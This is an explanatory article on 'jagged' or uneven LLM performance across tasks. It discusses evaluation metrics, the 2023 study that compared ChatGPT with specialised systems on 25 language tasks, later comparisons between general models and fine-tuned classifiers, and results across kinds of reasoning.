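# Uneven Ability Across Tasks in Large Language Models: The "Jack of All Trades, Master of None" Pattern

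## What uneven ability means and how it is measured

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known examples. Developers train an LLM on a very large body of writing, then train it further to follow instructions. People use the same model for many tasks, including translation, programming, arithmetic and legal questions, but it can do very well on one kind of problem and badly on another. Researchers call this unevenness, or jaggedness, and how large it looks depends heavily on what they compare the scores with.

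### Testing a model on one task

A task is one kind of problem with its own inputs and its own way of scoring answers. Researchers test a model on a task with a benchmark, a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule. In *ChatGPT*, Kocoń, Cichecki and colleagues (2023) tested OpenAI's chatbot on 25 language tasks a few months after its release. One was natural language inference, which in its simplest form means deciding whether one sentence follows from another. In one item, the opening statement reported that Dana Reeve, the widow of the actor Christopher Reeve, had died of lung cancer at 44. The second sentence was "Christopher Reeve had an accident". The prompt (the text given to the model) asked for one of two labels, "entailment" or "not_entailment". ChatGPT chose "entailment", which counted as an error because the label in the answer key is "not_entailment". Reeve did have a serious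 riding accident, but the opening statement doesn't imply it.

The team did this for all 277 items, compared the answers with the key and reported one score. ChatGPT sometimes replied in whole sentences, misspelled a label or made up a new one, so some replies needed processing by hand before scoring. On four of the tasks, this was true of more than 15% of the replies.

The prompt may also contain solved examples. The terms for this come from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. In a zero-shot test, the model gets only an instruction. In a one-shot test it also gets one solved example, and in a few-shot test it gets several, typically 10 to 100 in that paper. These examples do not change the model itself, unlike fine-tuning, in which developers retrain the model on what are usually thousands of labelled examples. The number of examples in the prompt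 can greatly affect the results. When GPT-3 had to recover a word with stray punctuation or spaces between its letters, it succeeded 8% of the time zero-shot, 45% with one example and 67% with many. Someone who saw only the 8% would conclude that the model lacked the ability, when much of the problem may have been that it had not seen what the task looked like.

Accuracy, the most common score, is the share of items answered correctly. It can overstate a model's ability when one answer is much more frequent than the others. The spam test in the 2023 study had 966 ordinary text messages and 149 spam messages, so a program that always answers "not spam" would reach 87% accuracy without detecting any spam. Macro F1 corrects for this. For each label, researchers compute precision *p* (the share of items given that label that were labeled correctly) and recall *r* (the share of items belonging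 to that label that the model found). They combine the two as F1 = 2*pr* / (*p* + *r*), and macro F1 is the average of F1 over all labels, with rare labels counting as much as common ones. The program that always answers "not spam" gets an F1 of 93% on ordinary messages and zero on spam, so its macro F1 is 46%. ChatGPT scored 90% accuracy and 83% macro F1 on this test, which put it about 3 points above that program in accuracy and about 37 points above it in macro F1.

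Every score also needs comparing with the chance level, which is the score that guessing would earn. Chance is about 50% with two equally common labels, 33% with three, 5% with twenty, and close to zero when the model has to write out a number or a phrase. GPT-3 scored 49.4% on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, which is no evidence of ability because guessing would do as well. The same score on a task with twenty possible answers would be far above chance.

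The word "inference" often causes confusion because it has two meanings. In "natural language inference", it means drawing a conclusion from given information. Engineers also use it to mean running a model that has already been trained. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) uses this second sense when it states that learning may occur "during inference". Kocoń and colleagues use both senses in a single paper. A claim that a model is "better at inference" could therefore refer to its reasoning or to how much it costs to run.

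### The names for the pattern

GPT-3's developers noted in 2020 that the model's performance varied widely across tasks, but the names for this pattern came later. "Jack of all trades, master of none" is the subtitle of a 2023 study that tested ChatGPT on 25 tasks and found it usable on most but worse than the best specialised system on every one. In September 2023 Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues released *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a working paper about an experiment with management consultants. They described a "jagged" frontier, meaning that AI does some tasks easily but fails at others that seem about as difficult. The researcher Andrej Karpathy posted the phrase "jagged intelligence" on 25 July 2024, with the example of a model that could not tell whether 9.11 or 9.9 is larger. Ethan Mollick, a co-author of the frontier paper, replied with a link to it, and Karpathy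 acknowledged that he might have come across the term before. O'Toole (2026) reconstructed the exchange in *Phrase*, a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list. By June 2026 "jagged intelligence" was familiar enough for Melanie Mitchell to use it as the title of an essay for general readers in The Yale Review.

These names mean different things, though people use them interchangeably. "Master of none" means that on each task, something else is better. A model that was second-best at everything by exactly the same margin would be a perfect jack of all trades with no unevenness. "Jagged" means that ability differs between tasks, usually with the added idea that people can't guess where the differences lie. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) lists later, broader uses of the word, for cases where a larger model does worse than a smaller one or where more computation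 on a problem lowers accuracy. Those findings are about how one score changes with model size or computation, and they can hold for a model whose scores are quite level across tasks.

### Three yardsticks

Any claim that a model is uneven needs a point of comparison. Studies compare a model's results with those of the best specialised system for each task, with what people find easy or hard, or with the model's own results when someone repeats or rewords the question.

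A specialised system is a model trained or tuned for one task, and the best result known on a task is the "state of the art", or SOTA. Kocoń and colleagues turned the comparison into a number they called loss:

loss = 100% × (best specialised score − model's score) / best specialised score

A model that scores 72 where the best system scores 80 has a loss of 10%. This is the right measure for a company deciding whether to keep its purpose-built spam filter or use a chatbot instead. Its weakness is that the best score changes over time and depends on how hard other people have worked on the task, so a small loss may only mean that nobody has built a good system yet. Specialized systems also don't always win. In 2020, GPT-3 scored 82.8% on a test of everyday physical reasoning, while the best fine-tuned model before it scored 79.4%, so GPT-3's loss was negative. The measure is much less useful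 on tasks where general models already hold the record.

Most writers who call a model's ability "jagged" are comparing it with human ability. Mollick, in One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI*, recalls that the co-authors wanted a word for strengths and failures that did not follow human intuitions of difficulty. Helen Toner, in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, gives the example of leading models from 2024 that answered around half of a set of PhD-level science questions but had trouble saying whether two lines in a picture crossed once or twice. Fang, Wo and colleagues (2026), in *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities*, use the term "ability inversion" for cases like this, where a model looks strong on advanced work but is unreliable on basic operations. They add that a failed test does not show why the model failed. A model that gets a reasoning problem wrong may have reasoned badly,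 or may have lost track of something earlier in the text.

One objection to judging models by what people find hard is that this varies from person to person. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that the human comparison class is ill-defined because people differ by schooling, culture and tools, no agreed list of tasks exists, and people routinely fail at large-scale arithmetic that is trivial for a machine. Measured against a calculator, human ability is uneven too. The objection seems right when applied to "human-level" as a definition of general intelligence, but it matters less for everyday comparisons between models and people. People decide what to hand over to a model partly by extrapolating, and as Mitchell points out, one skill in a person often predicts similar skills. Knowing whether that habit fails with models is useful even if the human ordering of tasks is rough.

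Intuitions about which problems are easy need checking. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind benchmark of elementary problems, started from 315 problems that reviewers had judged easy to solve with common sense or plain perception. The team gave each problem to four people with pen and paper, who got 80.3% right overall. The team then removed the problems that fewer than three of the four people solved, about a fifth of the total. After further checks, 136 problems remained. Even on these, people scored only 90.8%, so a model that scores 95% does better than a typical person, even if its remaining errors look silly.

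The last yardstick is a model's consistency across repeated attempts at the same task, which can be measured without comparing it to specialists or people. An LLM assigns probabilities to possible next words and usually chooses among them partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. A slight rewording can also change the answer. For example, two hypothetical models might each average 90% on a task. One always fails the same tenth of the items and solves the rest, while the other has a 90% chance of solving any item on each attempt. If each question is asked four times, the first model solves 90% of the items on all four tries, but the second solves only about 66% (0.9⁴). Researchers distinguish such cases with pass@k, the share of tasks solved at least once in k attempts, and pass^k, the share solved in all k attempts.

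*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) builds an economic theory around this kind of local unreliability. A user cares about the question at hand but usually sees only an average. Gans compares the model's knowledge to the supports of a bridge, with answers becoming less reliable between them. Suppose the spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but someone walking across spends 80% of the way on the long spans, so the span underfoot averages 6.8 metres (0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8). The walker therefore meets more weakness than the average span suggests. Doubling the number of supports cuts the spans to 1 and 4 metres, which makes the whole bridge safer, but the walker still spends 80% of the way on the longer spans. The theory makes convenient assumptions. In particular, the gap between 5 and 6.8 appears only if a benchmark gives every span equal weight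 regardless of length, and a benchmark that sampled questions the way users ask them would not have this gap. Still, the theory shows how average scores could rise for years while users keep running into failures in the same proportions.

### Why raw scores mislead

Suppose a single model gets the scores below. The figures are invented, and the labels within each task are equally common.

| Task | Score used | Chance level | Model | Best specialised system | Model as share of best | Share of the distance from chance to best |
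|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does sentence B follow from A? (2 labels) | Accuracy | 50 | 81 | 90 | 90% | 78% |
| Reading questions (4 options) | Accuracy | 25 | 72 | 80 | 90% | 85% |
| Same word, same meaning? (2 labels) | Accuracy | 50 | 54 | 60 | 90% | 40% |
| Which emoji fits? (20 labels) | Macro F1 | 5 | 36 | 40 | 90% | 89% |

The raw scores run from 36 to 81, which makes the model look very uneven. Dividing each score by the best specialised result removes the unevenness, because the model scores exactly 10% below that result on every task. The emoji score is low because no system does well at guessing emoji. This is realistic, since the best specialised systems in the 2023 study ranged from 32% on emoji prediction to 99% on spam.

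Dividing by the best result also has a flaw, because it ignores how well random guessing would do. On the word-meaning task, guessing would score 50, which is already 83% of the best result, so the model's 90% mostly reflects what guessing would achieve. The last column instead shows how much of the gap between chance and the best result the model has covered, which is 40% on word meanings and 89% on emoji. By this measure, emoji, the task with the lowest raw score, is the model's best. None of the three columns is the single correct measure, but a reader should know which one a claim about unevenness uses.

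Even within a single task, the measured gap between models depends on the metric. In the 2023 study, ChatGPT scored 71.4% for accuracy and 44.1% for macro F1 on a set of Polish consumer reviews, compared with 96.7% and 76.4% for the specialised system. For the same answers, ChatGPT's score was 26% lower than the specialised system's by accuracy and 42% lower by macro F1.

Small tests add noise, which looks like unevenness. One of the 25 tasks had only 71 items, so a single item moved the score by 1.4 points, and a reasonable margin of error for ChatGPT's 82% is about nine points either way. *GENSTRAT* (2026), a study of how models play strategic games, uses a more careful method than most. It divides each result by how much the payoffs in that game vary under random play before measuring how unevenly a model performs across games. Even so, splitting the data for nine models into random halves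 produced two rankings of the models by unevenness that agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.57.

Some unevenness remains after these corrections. GPT-3 was tested with examples in the prompt on two reading-comprehension benchmarks scored with the same metric. It scored 85.0 on one, which was 94% of the best specialised system's 90.7. On the other, which required counting and arithmetic over the text, it scored 36.5, or 41% of the best specialised system's 89.1.

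A model can be even by one measure and uneven by another. The invented model in the table scores 90% of what the specialists score on every task, but if the specialists are strong where people struggle and weak where people don't, the model will seem as uneven to a human user as they do. Evenness also differs from consistency. A model that scores 95% on every task but makes different mistakes each time is even across tasks and unreliable on any given question. A model that handles nine tasks perfectly and fails the tenth in the same way every time is very uneven but entirely consistent, so its users can do the tenth task themselves.

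## ChatGPT against specialised systems on 25 language tasks

Kocoń and colleagues at Wrocław University of Science and Technology in Poland tested ChatGPT on 25 tasks to see whether it could replace the systems that companies and researchers already used to analyse text. They deliberately did not assess how well it wrote. Nearly all the tasks therefore require choosing from a list of labels, and the rest require a short answer that a program can check.

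The team called nine of the tasks "semantic", meaning that the answer lies in the text itself, such as whether two sentences use a word in the same sense. It called the other 16 "pragmatic", meaning that the answer depends on how a reader takes the text, such as whether it is funny or offensive, or which emotion it arouses.

OpenAI did not yet sell automated access to ChatGPT, so the team sent its prompts through unofficial software and up to 20 user accounts. OpenAI usually blocked an account temporarily after about 50 prompts in an hour, and even at the end of the study the team could send only 2,000 to 3,000 a day. For most of the larger tests, the team used a random sample of about 1,000 items. The study used more than 38,000 prompts in total. For the comparison, the team reran the best available specialised system where it could, and otherwise took the score from the paper that had introduced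 that system.

### The results

The table is sorted from the smallest loss to the largest. Loss is ChatGPT's shortfall as a percentage of the specialised system's score. The scores are accuracy or F1.

| Task | ChatGPT | Best specialised system | Loss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 88.1 | 92.1 | 4.4 |
| Is the sentence grammatical? | 80.8 | 86.4 | 6.5 |
| Is the tweet sarcastic? | 49.9 | 53.6 | 6.9 |
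| Is the comment aggressive? | 69.1 | 74.5 | 7.2 |
| School reading exam | 76.4 | 84.7 | 9.9 |
| Would a given person call the comment aggressive? | 72.6 | 81.0 | 10.4 |
| Is the comment unhealthy, and in what way? | 45.2 | 51.0 | 11.3 |
| Which dictionary sense does the word have? | 73.3 | 83.2 | 11.9 |
| Sentiment of a tweet | 63.3 | 72.1 | 12.1 |
| Is the text a joke? | 86.5 | 98.5 | 12.2 |
| Same word, same meaning? | 64.6 | 74.0 | 12.7 |
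| School arithmetic | 71.4 | 83.2 | 14.2 |
| Is the tweet for or against a topic? | 56.4 | 67.4 | 16.3 |
| Inference that turns on a pronoun (WNLI) | 81.7 | 97.9 | 16.6 |
| Is the text message spam? | 82.7 | 99.4 | 16.8 |
| Emotions in Polish opinions | 53.2 | 68.0 | 21.8 |
| Questions about a passage, some unanswerable | 69.2 | 90.8 | 23.7 |
| Would a given person call the comment unhealthy? | 54.0 | 70.9 | 23.8 |
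| Sentiment of Polish reviews | 44.1 | 76.4 | 42.3 |
| Which emoji fits the tweet? | 18.2 | 32.2 | 43.5 |
| Emotions in Reddit comments (GoEmotions) | 25.6 | 52.8 | 51.6 |
| The same for a given person (four versions) | 19.0–23.7 | 54.5–66.1 | 56.4–71.3 |

ChatGPT averaged 56.5% and the specialised systems 73.7%. Its mean loss was 25.5%, and it did not win a single task.

ChatGPT's losses differed even between tasks that look alike. It lost 4.4% on one test of natural language inference and 16.6% on another. The second, WNLI, depends on working out what a pronoun refers to. For example, given "The drain is clogged with hair. It has to be cleaned", the model must decide whether the hair has to be cleaned. Both tests are small, and the margin of error on the first is about four points either way, so ChatGPT's four-point deficit there is close to a tie. The margin on WNLI is wider, but the gap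 is large enough that ChatGPT was clearly behind.

ChatGPT did worse on the "same word, same meaning?" task than its 12.7% loss suggests, once chance performance is taken into account. Its score was 61% of the way from chance to the best score, compared with about 90% on the first inference test.

The team also defined a task's difficulty as 100 minus the best specialised score and found a correlation of 0.46 between difficulty and loss. They concluded that ChatGPT falls further behind on harder tasks, but this looks doubtful. Both quantities depend on the best score, and because the loss is the gap divided by that score, a low best score inflates it. ChatGPT trailed by 14 points on emoji and almost 17 on spam, yet its loss was 43.5% on emoji and 16.8% on spam. The correlation also depends on the emotion tasks, which were hard for the specialised systems and on which ChatGPT did badly. Among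 the other 17 tasks, the correlation calculated from the published table is about −0.15, which is negligible with so few tasks.

### The weight of the emotion tasks

Kocoń and colleagues classified eight of the 25 tasks as emotional. ChatGPT's mean loss was 52.6% on these tasks and 12.8% on the other 17. Five of the eight use GoEmotions, a dataset of about 58,000 Reddit comments with 27 emotion labels plus "neutral".

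One of the five rows is the ordinary test. In the other four, ChatGPT had to predict which emotions a particular person had chosen, after seeing zero, one, two or three comments that person had already labelled. The three versions with examples are all compared with the same score, 66.1, from a system built for personalised prediction. The examples helped ChatGPT little. With three examples instead of none, its accuracy rose from 19.5% to 23.6%, but its macro F1 fell from 23.7 to 23.4.

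These four rows are variants of one experiment, so they probably shouldn't make up nearly a sixth of the average. The mean loss over the other 21 tasks is 17.9%. The median loss over all 25 is 16.3%, which is probably the fairest single measure of how far ChatGPT trailed the specialised systems on a typical task.

The claim that ChatGPT was less stable than the specialised systems also depends on the emotion tasks. Over all 25 tasks, the standard deviation of ChatGPT's scores was 23.3 points, against 16.7 for the specialised systems. Over the 17 tasks without emotion, it was 12.8 against 14.4, so ChatGPT's raw scores varied slightly less than theirs. Its losses on these 17 tasks still ranged from 4.4% to 23.8%.

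Part of the poor result on GoEmotions comes from the dataset, whose labels are very unequal in number. *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (2026) counts 12,823 "neutral" comments among the single-label training examples, but only 39 for grief and 51 for pride. In the test data the rarest emotion has six examples among 5,427 comments, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain about one. Macro F1 gives that one comment the same weight as all the neutral ones together. A system trained on the dataset learns how rarely people used each label, but ChatGPT had no access to that information.

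The labels are also matters of opinion. According to *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), three or five people out of a pool of 82 labelled each comment. Kocoń and colleagues had a psychologist and a linguist review 100 comments on which ChatGPT and the official label disagreed. They accepted ChatGPT's answer in 73% of cases and the official one in 61%, sometimes accepting both. On disputed cases of aggression, however, the experts accepted 51% of ChatGPT's answers and 68% of the official labels. Where several answers are defensible, a low score partly reflects disagreement among people, and even the best specialised system scored only 52.8 on GoEmotions.

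### How demanding the comparison was

ChatGPT faced a different specialised system on almost every dataset, and none of those systems competed on all 25 tasks. A spam filter, for example, can't answer reading questions. "Master of none" therefore means that ChatGPT lost to a set of systems chosen after the fact, each because it was the best at its own task, which is a test that most people and most good products would also fail.

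Most of the specialists also had the advantage of training on examples from the same dataset as the test, labelled by the same annotators under the same instructions. ChatGPT usually got a one-paragraph instruction. But it may have seen some of the test data. The team thought it highly probable that 13 of the 25 tasks used data from ChatGPT's training, and losses tended to be smaller on those. One dataset, of emotions in Polish opinions, was unpublished, so ChatGPT could not have seen it. ChatGPT's loss there was 21.8%, the smallest of the eight emotion tasks, which suggests that prior exposure doesn't explain the overall pattern.

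The sarcasm result probably means very little. ChatGPT's accuracy was 50%, the same as guessing. The specialised system scored 53.6 when the team reran it, but its developers had published a score of 95.5. Using the published score would raise ChatGPT's loss from 6.9% to 48%. In the paper's two sample prompts for this task, the team asked ChatGPT whether a tweet was "funny" or "not funny", rather than whether it was sarcastic.

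When the team tried other prompts on the Polish reviews, ChatGPT's score rose from 44.1 to as much as 58.9, which would cut the loss from 42% to 23%. On the two inference tests, every alternative prompt lowered the score, by 4 to 13 points. These trials used OpenAI's official interface, which had since become available, so the prompts may not explain all of the change.

Another possible flaw is that the team did not start a new conversation for each question, so earlier questions and answers could have influenced later ones. They checked this on the passage questions, where ChatGPT's F1 was 69.2 originally and 67.2 with a separate conversation for every question. Repeating the original procedure a week later gave 68.7. The effect is small on this task, and they did not check other tasks.

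### GPT-4 and a larger survey

OpenAI released GPT-4 during the study, but the team could run it on only five of the tasks because of a limit of 25 prompts every three hours.

| Task | ChatGPT's loss (%) | GPT-4's loss (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 4.3 | 0.9 |
| Inference that turns on a pronoun | 16.5 | 6.4 |
| Questions about a passage | 23.8 | 16.0 |
| Sentiment of Polish reviews | 42.3 | 46.3 |
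| Emotions in Reddit comments | 51.6 | 56.3 |

GPT-4 did better than ChatGPT on the three tasks where ChatGPT was closest to the specialists, and slightly worse on the two where ChatGPT was furthest behind. The average loss fell from 27.7% to 25.2%, but performance became more uneven, with the standard deviation of the losses rising from 19.2 to 24.7. This comparison covers only five tasks, with one prompt each.

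In *A Systematic Study and Comprehensive Evaluation of ChatGPT on Benchmark Datasets*, Laskar, Bari and colleagues (2023) tested ChatGPT far more widely, analysing 255,000 responses across 140 tasks. They included translation, programming and summarising, which the Polish team had left out. They similarly found that ChatGPT could attempt a very wide range of tasks and did impressively on several, but was "far from" solving many of the hard ones reliably and generally did worse than systems tuned for a single task. Summarising was a partial exception, because people who compared the summaries preferred ChatGPT's.

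The 25 tasks are a sample of what specialised systems were built to do, not of what people want from a chatbot, which limits how far the 2023 slogan "jack of all trades, master of none" applies. Kocoń and colleagues cite an OpenAI finding that only 18% of people who used GPT-3 through its programming interface asked for anything like a standard language-analysis task.

### Newer models against tuned systems

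By 2025 general models had caught up on sentiment. *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025) compared them with a smaller model fine-tuned on a large set of hand-labelled texts. Given only an instruction, most general models matched or beat the fine-tuned model on sentiment. Only GPT-3.5-Turbo, which is closely related to the 2023 ChatGPT, and a reduced version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 consistently did worse. The fine-tuned model still beat most of the general models at recognising a text's genre or topic.

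Recent papers in this literature can test older models. *Unraveling Emotions with Pre-Trained Models* (2025) reports an F-score of 88% for a tuned model on six emotions, well ahead of the general models. But the general models it names include GPT-3.5, so the finding better reflects the models available in 2023 than those available in 2025.

Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues (2026) ran a much more recent test of emotion classification in *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification*. They had OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna label social media posts from ten datasets in five languages as joy, sadness, anger or fear. They compared it with encoders, small models that read a text and output a label, which they had fine-tuned on each dataset in turn. Luna averaged 70.6 in macro F1 and the main encoder 71.7. The true gap could be about four points, but even that is far smaller than the 52.6% average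 loss of 2023. Part of the change comes from an easier task, with four labels instead of 28, and from a weaker comparison, since these encoders are not the best known system for each dataset. The team also switched off Luna's reasoning mode to keep it fast, which may have lowered its accuracy.

The gap between Luna and the encoder varied widely around the average. Luna beat the encoder by 14 points on a German dataset called BRIGHTER and lost by more than 21 on GoEmotions, cut down to the four emotions. The other eight datasets showed no statistically reliable difference. The team estimated from this spread that Luna could plausibly finish anywhere from 24 points behind the encoder to 21 points ahead on a new dataset. Only the dataset changed between these comparisons, so a model can be uneven within what looks like one task.

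The same study shows that the specialists' advantage depended heavily on being tested on the dataset they were trained on. When the team trained the main encoder on one dataset and tested it on another, its average fell from 71.7 to 55.3, about 15 points below Luna. The second encoder, which had already learned from real emotion data in 19 languages, did better but still averaged 8.5 points below Luna. An organisation with thousands of labelled examples of its own texts should still consider tuning a model, but one that plans to reuse an emotion classifier trained on somebody else's data would probably do better with a general model.

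*BTZSC* (2026), a benchmark on which no system trains on the test tasks, found general models strong at identifying topics but somewhat behind the best systems of other kinds at recognising emotion and what a user wants. Such training by specialised systems therefore can't be the entire reason why emotion is hard for general models, though these results mostly concern fairly small open models.

The broadest recent comparison is *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (Šuppa and Kopčan, 2026). They took 24 papers published at leading language-technology conferences between 2024 and 2026 and replaced the model each paper had used to make predictions with a "decision model", which receives a question with a closed list of answers and returns a probability for each one. They used Jev, from TypeSafe AI, and gave it each paper's own definitions of the labels but no training examples.

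Jev matched or beat the published method on 12 of 46 test sets. It did so on all eight test sets where the published method had not learned from the task's labelled data, and on four of the 38 where it had. "Master of none" is therefore still close to the truth in one narrow sense, because on a labelled dataset, a model working from instructions alone usually loses to one that has trained on the labels.

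The result probably carries over to chatbots, although Jev is not one. OpenAI's decision model, which runs on GPT-6 Luna, fell in the same broad outcome group as Jev on 41 of the 45 test sets where both ran. Piccolo and colleagues found that this decision model and the ordinary version of Luna scored within a tenth of a point of each other on emotions.

On the median test set, Jev reached 86% of the published score, a loss of 14%. This is close to the 16.3% loss for ChatGPT in 2023, but general models could still have improved since then, because Šuppa and Kopčan picked 15 of their 24 papers for looking hard, and the specialised methods were also newer.

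The table below shows losses calculated with the 2023 formula, using scores from these studies and from *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026), which tested models on sorting reports of violent attacks by type. A negative loss means the model working from instructions scored higher than the specialised one.

| Task | Model with instructions only | Trained or tuned system | Loss (%) | Source |
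|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four emotions, German Reddit posts (BRIGHTER) | GPT-6 Luna, 85.4 | 71.2 | −20 | Piccolo and colleagues |
| Topic of a scientific paper, 53 labels | Jev, 79.0 | 70.2 | −13 | Šuppa and Kopčan |
| Attack reports: bombings | Gemini 3 Flash, 95 | 96 | 1 | *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* |
| Natural language inference, four labels | Jev, 76.8 | 92.4 | 17 | Šuppa and Kopčan |
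| Is the post for or against a claim? | Jev, 60.7 | 81.2 | 25 | Šuppa and Kopčan |
| Four emotions, GoEmotions | GPT-6 Luna, 56.3 | 77.8 | 28 | Piccolo and colleagues |
| Relation between two things, 352 labels | Jev, 54.1 | 89.1 | 39 | Šuppa and Kopčan |
| Attack reports: type "unknown" | Gemini 3 Flash, 7 | 65 | 89 | *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* |

The inference row shows that GPT-4 had nearly closed the gap on the two-label task by 2023, but the gap reappeared on a newer test with four labels. None of these studies repeated the two word-sense tasks, on which ChatGPT had scored about 12% below the specialised systems.

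### Why tuned systems still win

The attack reports show the problem most clearly. General models recognised bombings about as well as the tuned systems did, because such reports contain words like "explosion". On attacks that the human coders had labelled "unknown", three general models scored between 3 and 9, while the tuned systems scored 61 and 65. Nothing in a report marks its type as unknown, so a model has to learn when the coders gave up on a more specific label, which is far easier from labelled examples than from the word "unknown".

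Šuppa and Kopčan think unwritten habits of this kind are the most common cause of Jev's defeats. They name them as the cause on 18 of the 34 test sets where Jev fell short. In one collection of hateful posts, the annotators applied "Incitement to Violence" to posts that promoted hate groups or the supremacy of the writer's own group. Jev took the label literally and used it for 85 posts, compared with 150 in the answer key. The count of 18 is rough because a language model drafted these diagnoses and one of the two researchers checked them.

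They also tested whether unstated rules cause the errors. Stating the rules improved results by only 2.5 points on average, while rewriting the questions more thoroughly with the help of labelled examples improved them by 14.4 points. Either the written rules captured only part of what the annotators did, or much of the shortfall has some other cause.

Jev also did poorly on tasks with long lists of labels. It did not match the published method on any of the five test sets with more than 300 possible answers. One required it to rank 737 cyberattack techniques using only their names and descriptions, while the trained system had learned from examples.

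Kocoń and colleagues ended their paper by asking how ChatGPT would do if fine-tuned on the data from these tasks, which they could not answer in 2023. Šuppa and Kopčan's last experiment comes close to an answer. They took 13 scoring problems on which Jev had fallen short and gave each method 500 labelled training examples, plus a further set for choosing between versions. Using the training examples to improve Jev's questions and fit a small statistical model to its answers closed a median 72% of the gap to the published method, compared with 59% for a fine-tuned encoder and 97% for a fine-tuned Qwen3.8-27B, an open general-purpose LLM.

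After tuning on a few hundred examples for about an hour on one graphics processor, a general model became nearly as good as the specialist on the typical problem. It could hardly have done so if it had been unable to read the texts, so it had mostly lacked knowledge of how particular people had labelled them. The tuned Qwen model reached the published score, or came within half a point of it, on only six of the 13 problems.

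## Uneven results across kinds of reasoning

Kocoń and colleagues tested ChatGPT on natural language inference tasks, but a claim that a model is good or bad "at inference" usually covers more than those tasks. Philosophers distinguish several kinds of inference, and a model could do well on one and badly on another.

### Five kinds of inference

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce divided reasoning into deduction, induction and abduction. Yuan, Peng and colleagues (2025) point out in *MME-Reasoning* that the three differ in how they arrange a rule, a case and a result. A single example, such as a bag of balls, can therefore illustrate all three.

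| Kind | Given | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | All the balls in the bag are white. These balls came from the bag. | These balls are white. |
| Induction | These balls came from the bag. These balls are white. | All the balls in the bag are white. |
| Abduction | All the balls in the bag are white. These balls are white. | These balls came from the bag. |
| Causal inference | Ice cream sales and drownings both rise in hot weather. Would banning ice cream prevent drownings? | No. |
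| Natural language inference | "A man is playing the guitar on stage." "The man is asleep." | The second sentence contradicts the first. |

A deduction is valid if its conclusion is true in every situation where its premises are true. Induction goes from examples to a general rule, and it can fail because the next example may contradict the rule. Any few examples also fit many rules, which is why *From Efficiency to Adaptivity* (2025) includes a measure of each candidate rule's complexity in its formal definition of induction.

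Abduction means finding a plausible explanation for an observation. That explanation can also be wrong, because white balls, for example, could have come from somewhere else. Philosophers often call abduction "inference to the best explanation", but *Wiring the 'Why'* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of abduction in LLMs, separates it into two steps. The first is thinking of possible explanations, which is what Peirce mostly meant by abduction. The second is choosing the best of them, which is what "inference to the best explanation" emphasises.

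Causal inference means working out what produces what, and so what an intervention would change. Natural language inference is more a test format than a separate kind of inference, since judging how two sentences relate may take deduction, general knowledge or a guess about what the writer meant.

### ChatGPT on ten categories of reasoning

In *A Multitask, Multilingual, Multimodal Evaluation of ChatGPT on Reasoning, Hallucination, and Interactivity*, Bang, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2023) put 634 questions in ten categories to the December 2022 version of ChatGPT and checked the answers by hand.

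| Category | Test | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | bAbI task 15 | 28 of 30 |
| Deduction | EntailmentBank | 28 of 30 |
| Induction | bAbI task 16 | 20 of 30 |
| Induction | CLUTRR | 13 of 30 |
| Abduction | αNLI | 26 of 30 |
| Analogy | Letter strings | 30 of 30 |
| Cause and effect | e-CARE | 24 of 30 |
| Time | TimeDial | 26 of 30 |
| Common sense | Three tests | 25 to 28 of 30 |
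| Space | SpartQA | 28 of 64 |
| Space | StepGame | 26 of 60 |
| Mathematics | MATH | 13 of 30 (7 of 30 elsewhere in the paper) |
| Combining several facts | HotpotQA | 8 of 30 |

The average was 63.4%, and the team called ChatGPT an unreliable reasoner that was weaker at induction than at deduction or abduction. With 30 questions per test, a score of 20 has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points. The difference between 28 and 20 is therefore probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

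The wording of the prompt affected ChatGPT's bAbI scores more than the kind of inference did. A typical bAbI deduction item states that sheep are afraid of mice and that Winona is a sheep, then asks what Winona is afraid of. Asked the questions plainly, ChatGPT got 19 of 30 deductions right and none of 30 inductions. Told to make a reasonable inference from the facts, it got 28 and 20. That instruction raised the induction score by 67 percentage points, leaving it 27 points below the deduction score. Inductive conclusions are never certain, so a model that reads the question strictly may decline to draw one, and the score of zero may reflect this caution more than inability.

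The second induction test, CLUTRR, is a doubtful measure of induction for a different reason. It gives short stories about a family and asks how two members are related. Anyone who already knows what "aunt" and "grandson" mean can deduce the answer, so the score of 13 out of 30 may reflect difficulty with long chains of deduction. Researchers also disagree about how to classify other tests. Bang and colleagues counted e-CARE as causal reasoning, but it is classified as abduction in a 2026 benchmark discussed below.

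ChatGPT's accuracy on the same kind of spatial deduction depended on how the question described directions. On StepGame, it got 17 of 20 questions right with cardinal directions, 11 of 20 with diagonals and 5 of 20 with clock positions, such as "W is at K's 3 o'clock".

Bang and colleagues repeated the tests with GPT-4 in October 2023. GPT-4 generally did better than ChatGPT, especially on induction, mathematics, time, space and combining facts, but did about as well on common sense.

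### The same models on several kinds

In their survey, Salimi and colleagues pooled results from three later studies and found median accuracies of 80% for deduction, 42.5% for abduction and 28.8% for induction. The datasets differed for each kind of reasoning, so differences in their difficulty may explain part of these gaps. Salimi and colleagues also warn that controlled comparisons are scarce.

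Three studies tested the same models on more than one kind of inference, using a common format. Yuan and colleagues wrote or collected 1,188 questions with images, including school exam questions and logic puzzles, and removed those that needed specialist knowledge or could be answered just by looking. *ARCHE* (2025) had models extract the implicit chain of reasoning in a text and scored the steps by kind of inference. *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ando and colleagues, 2026) turned deductive problems into abductive ones.

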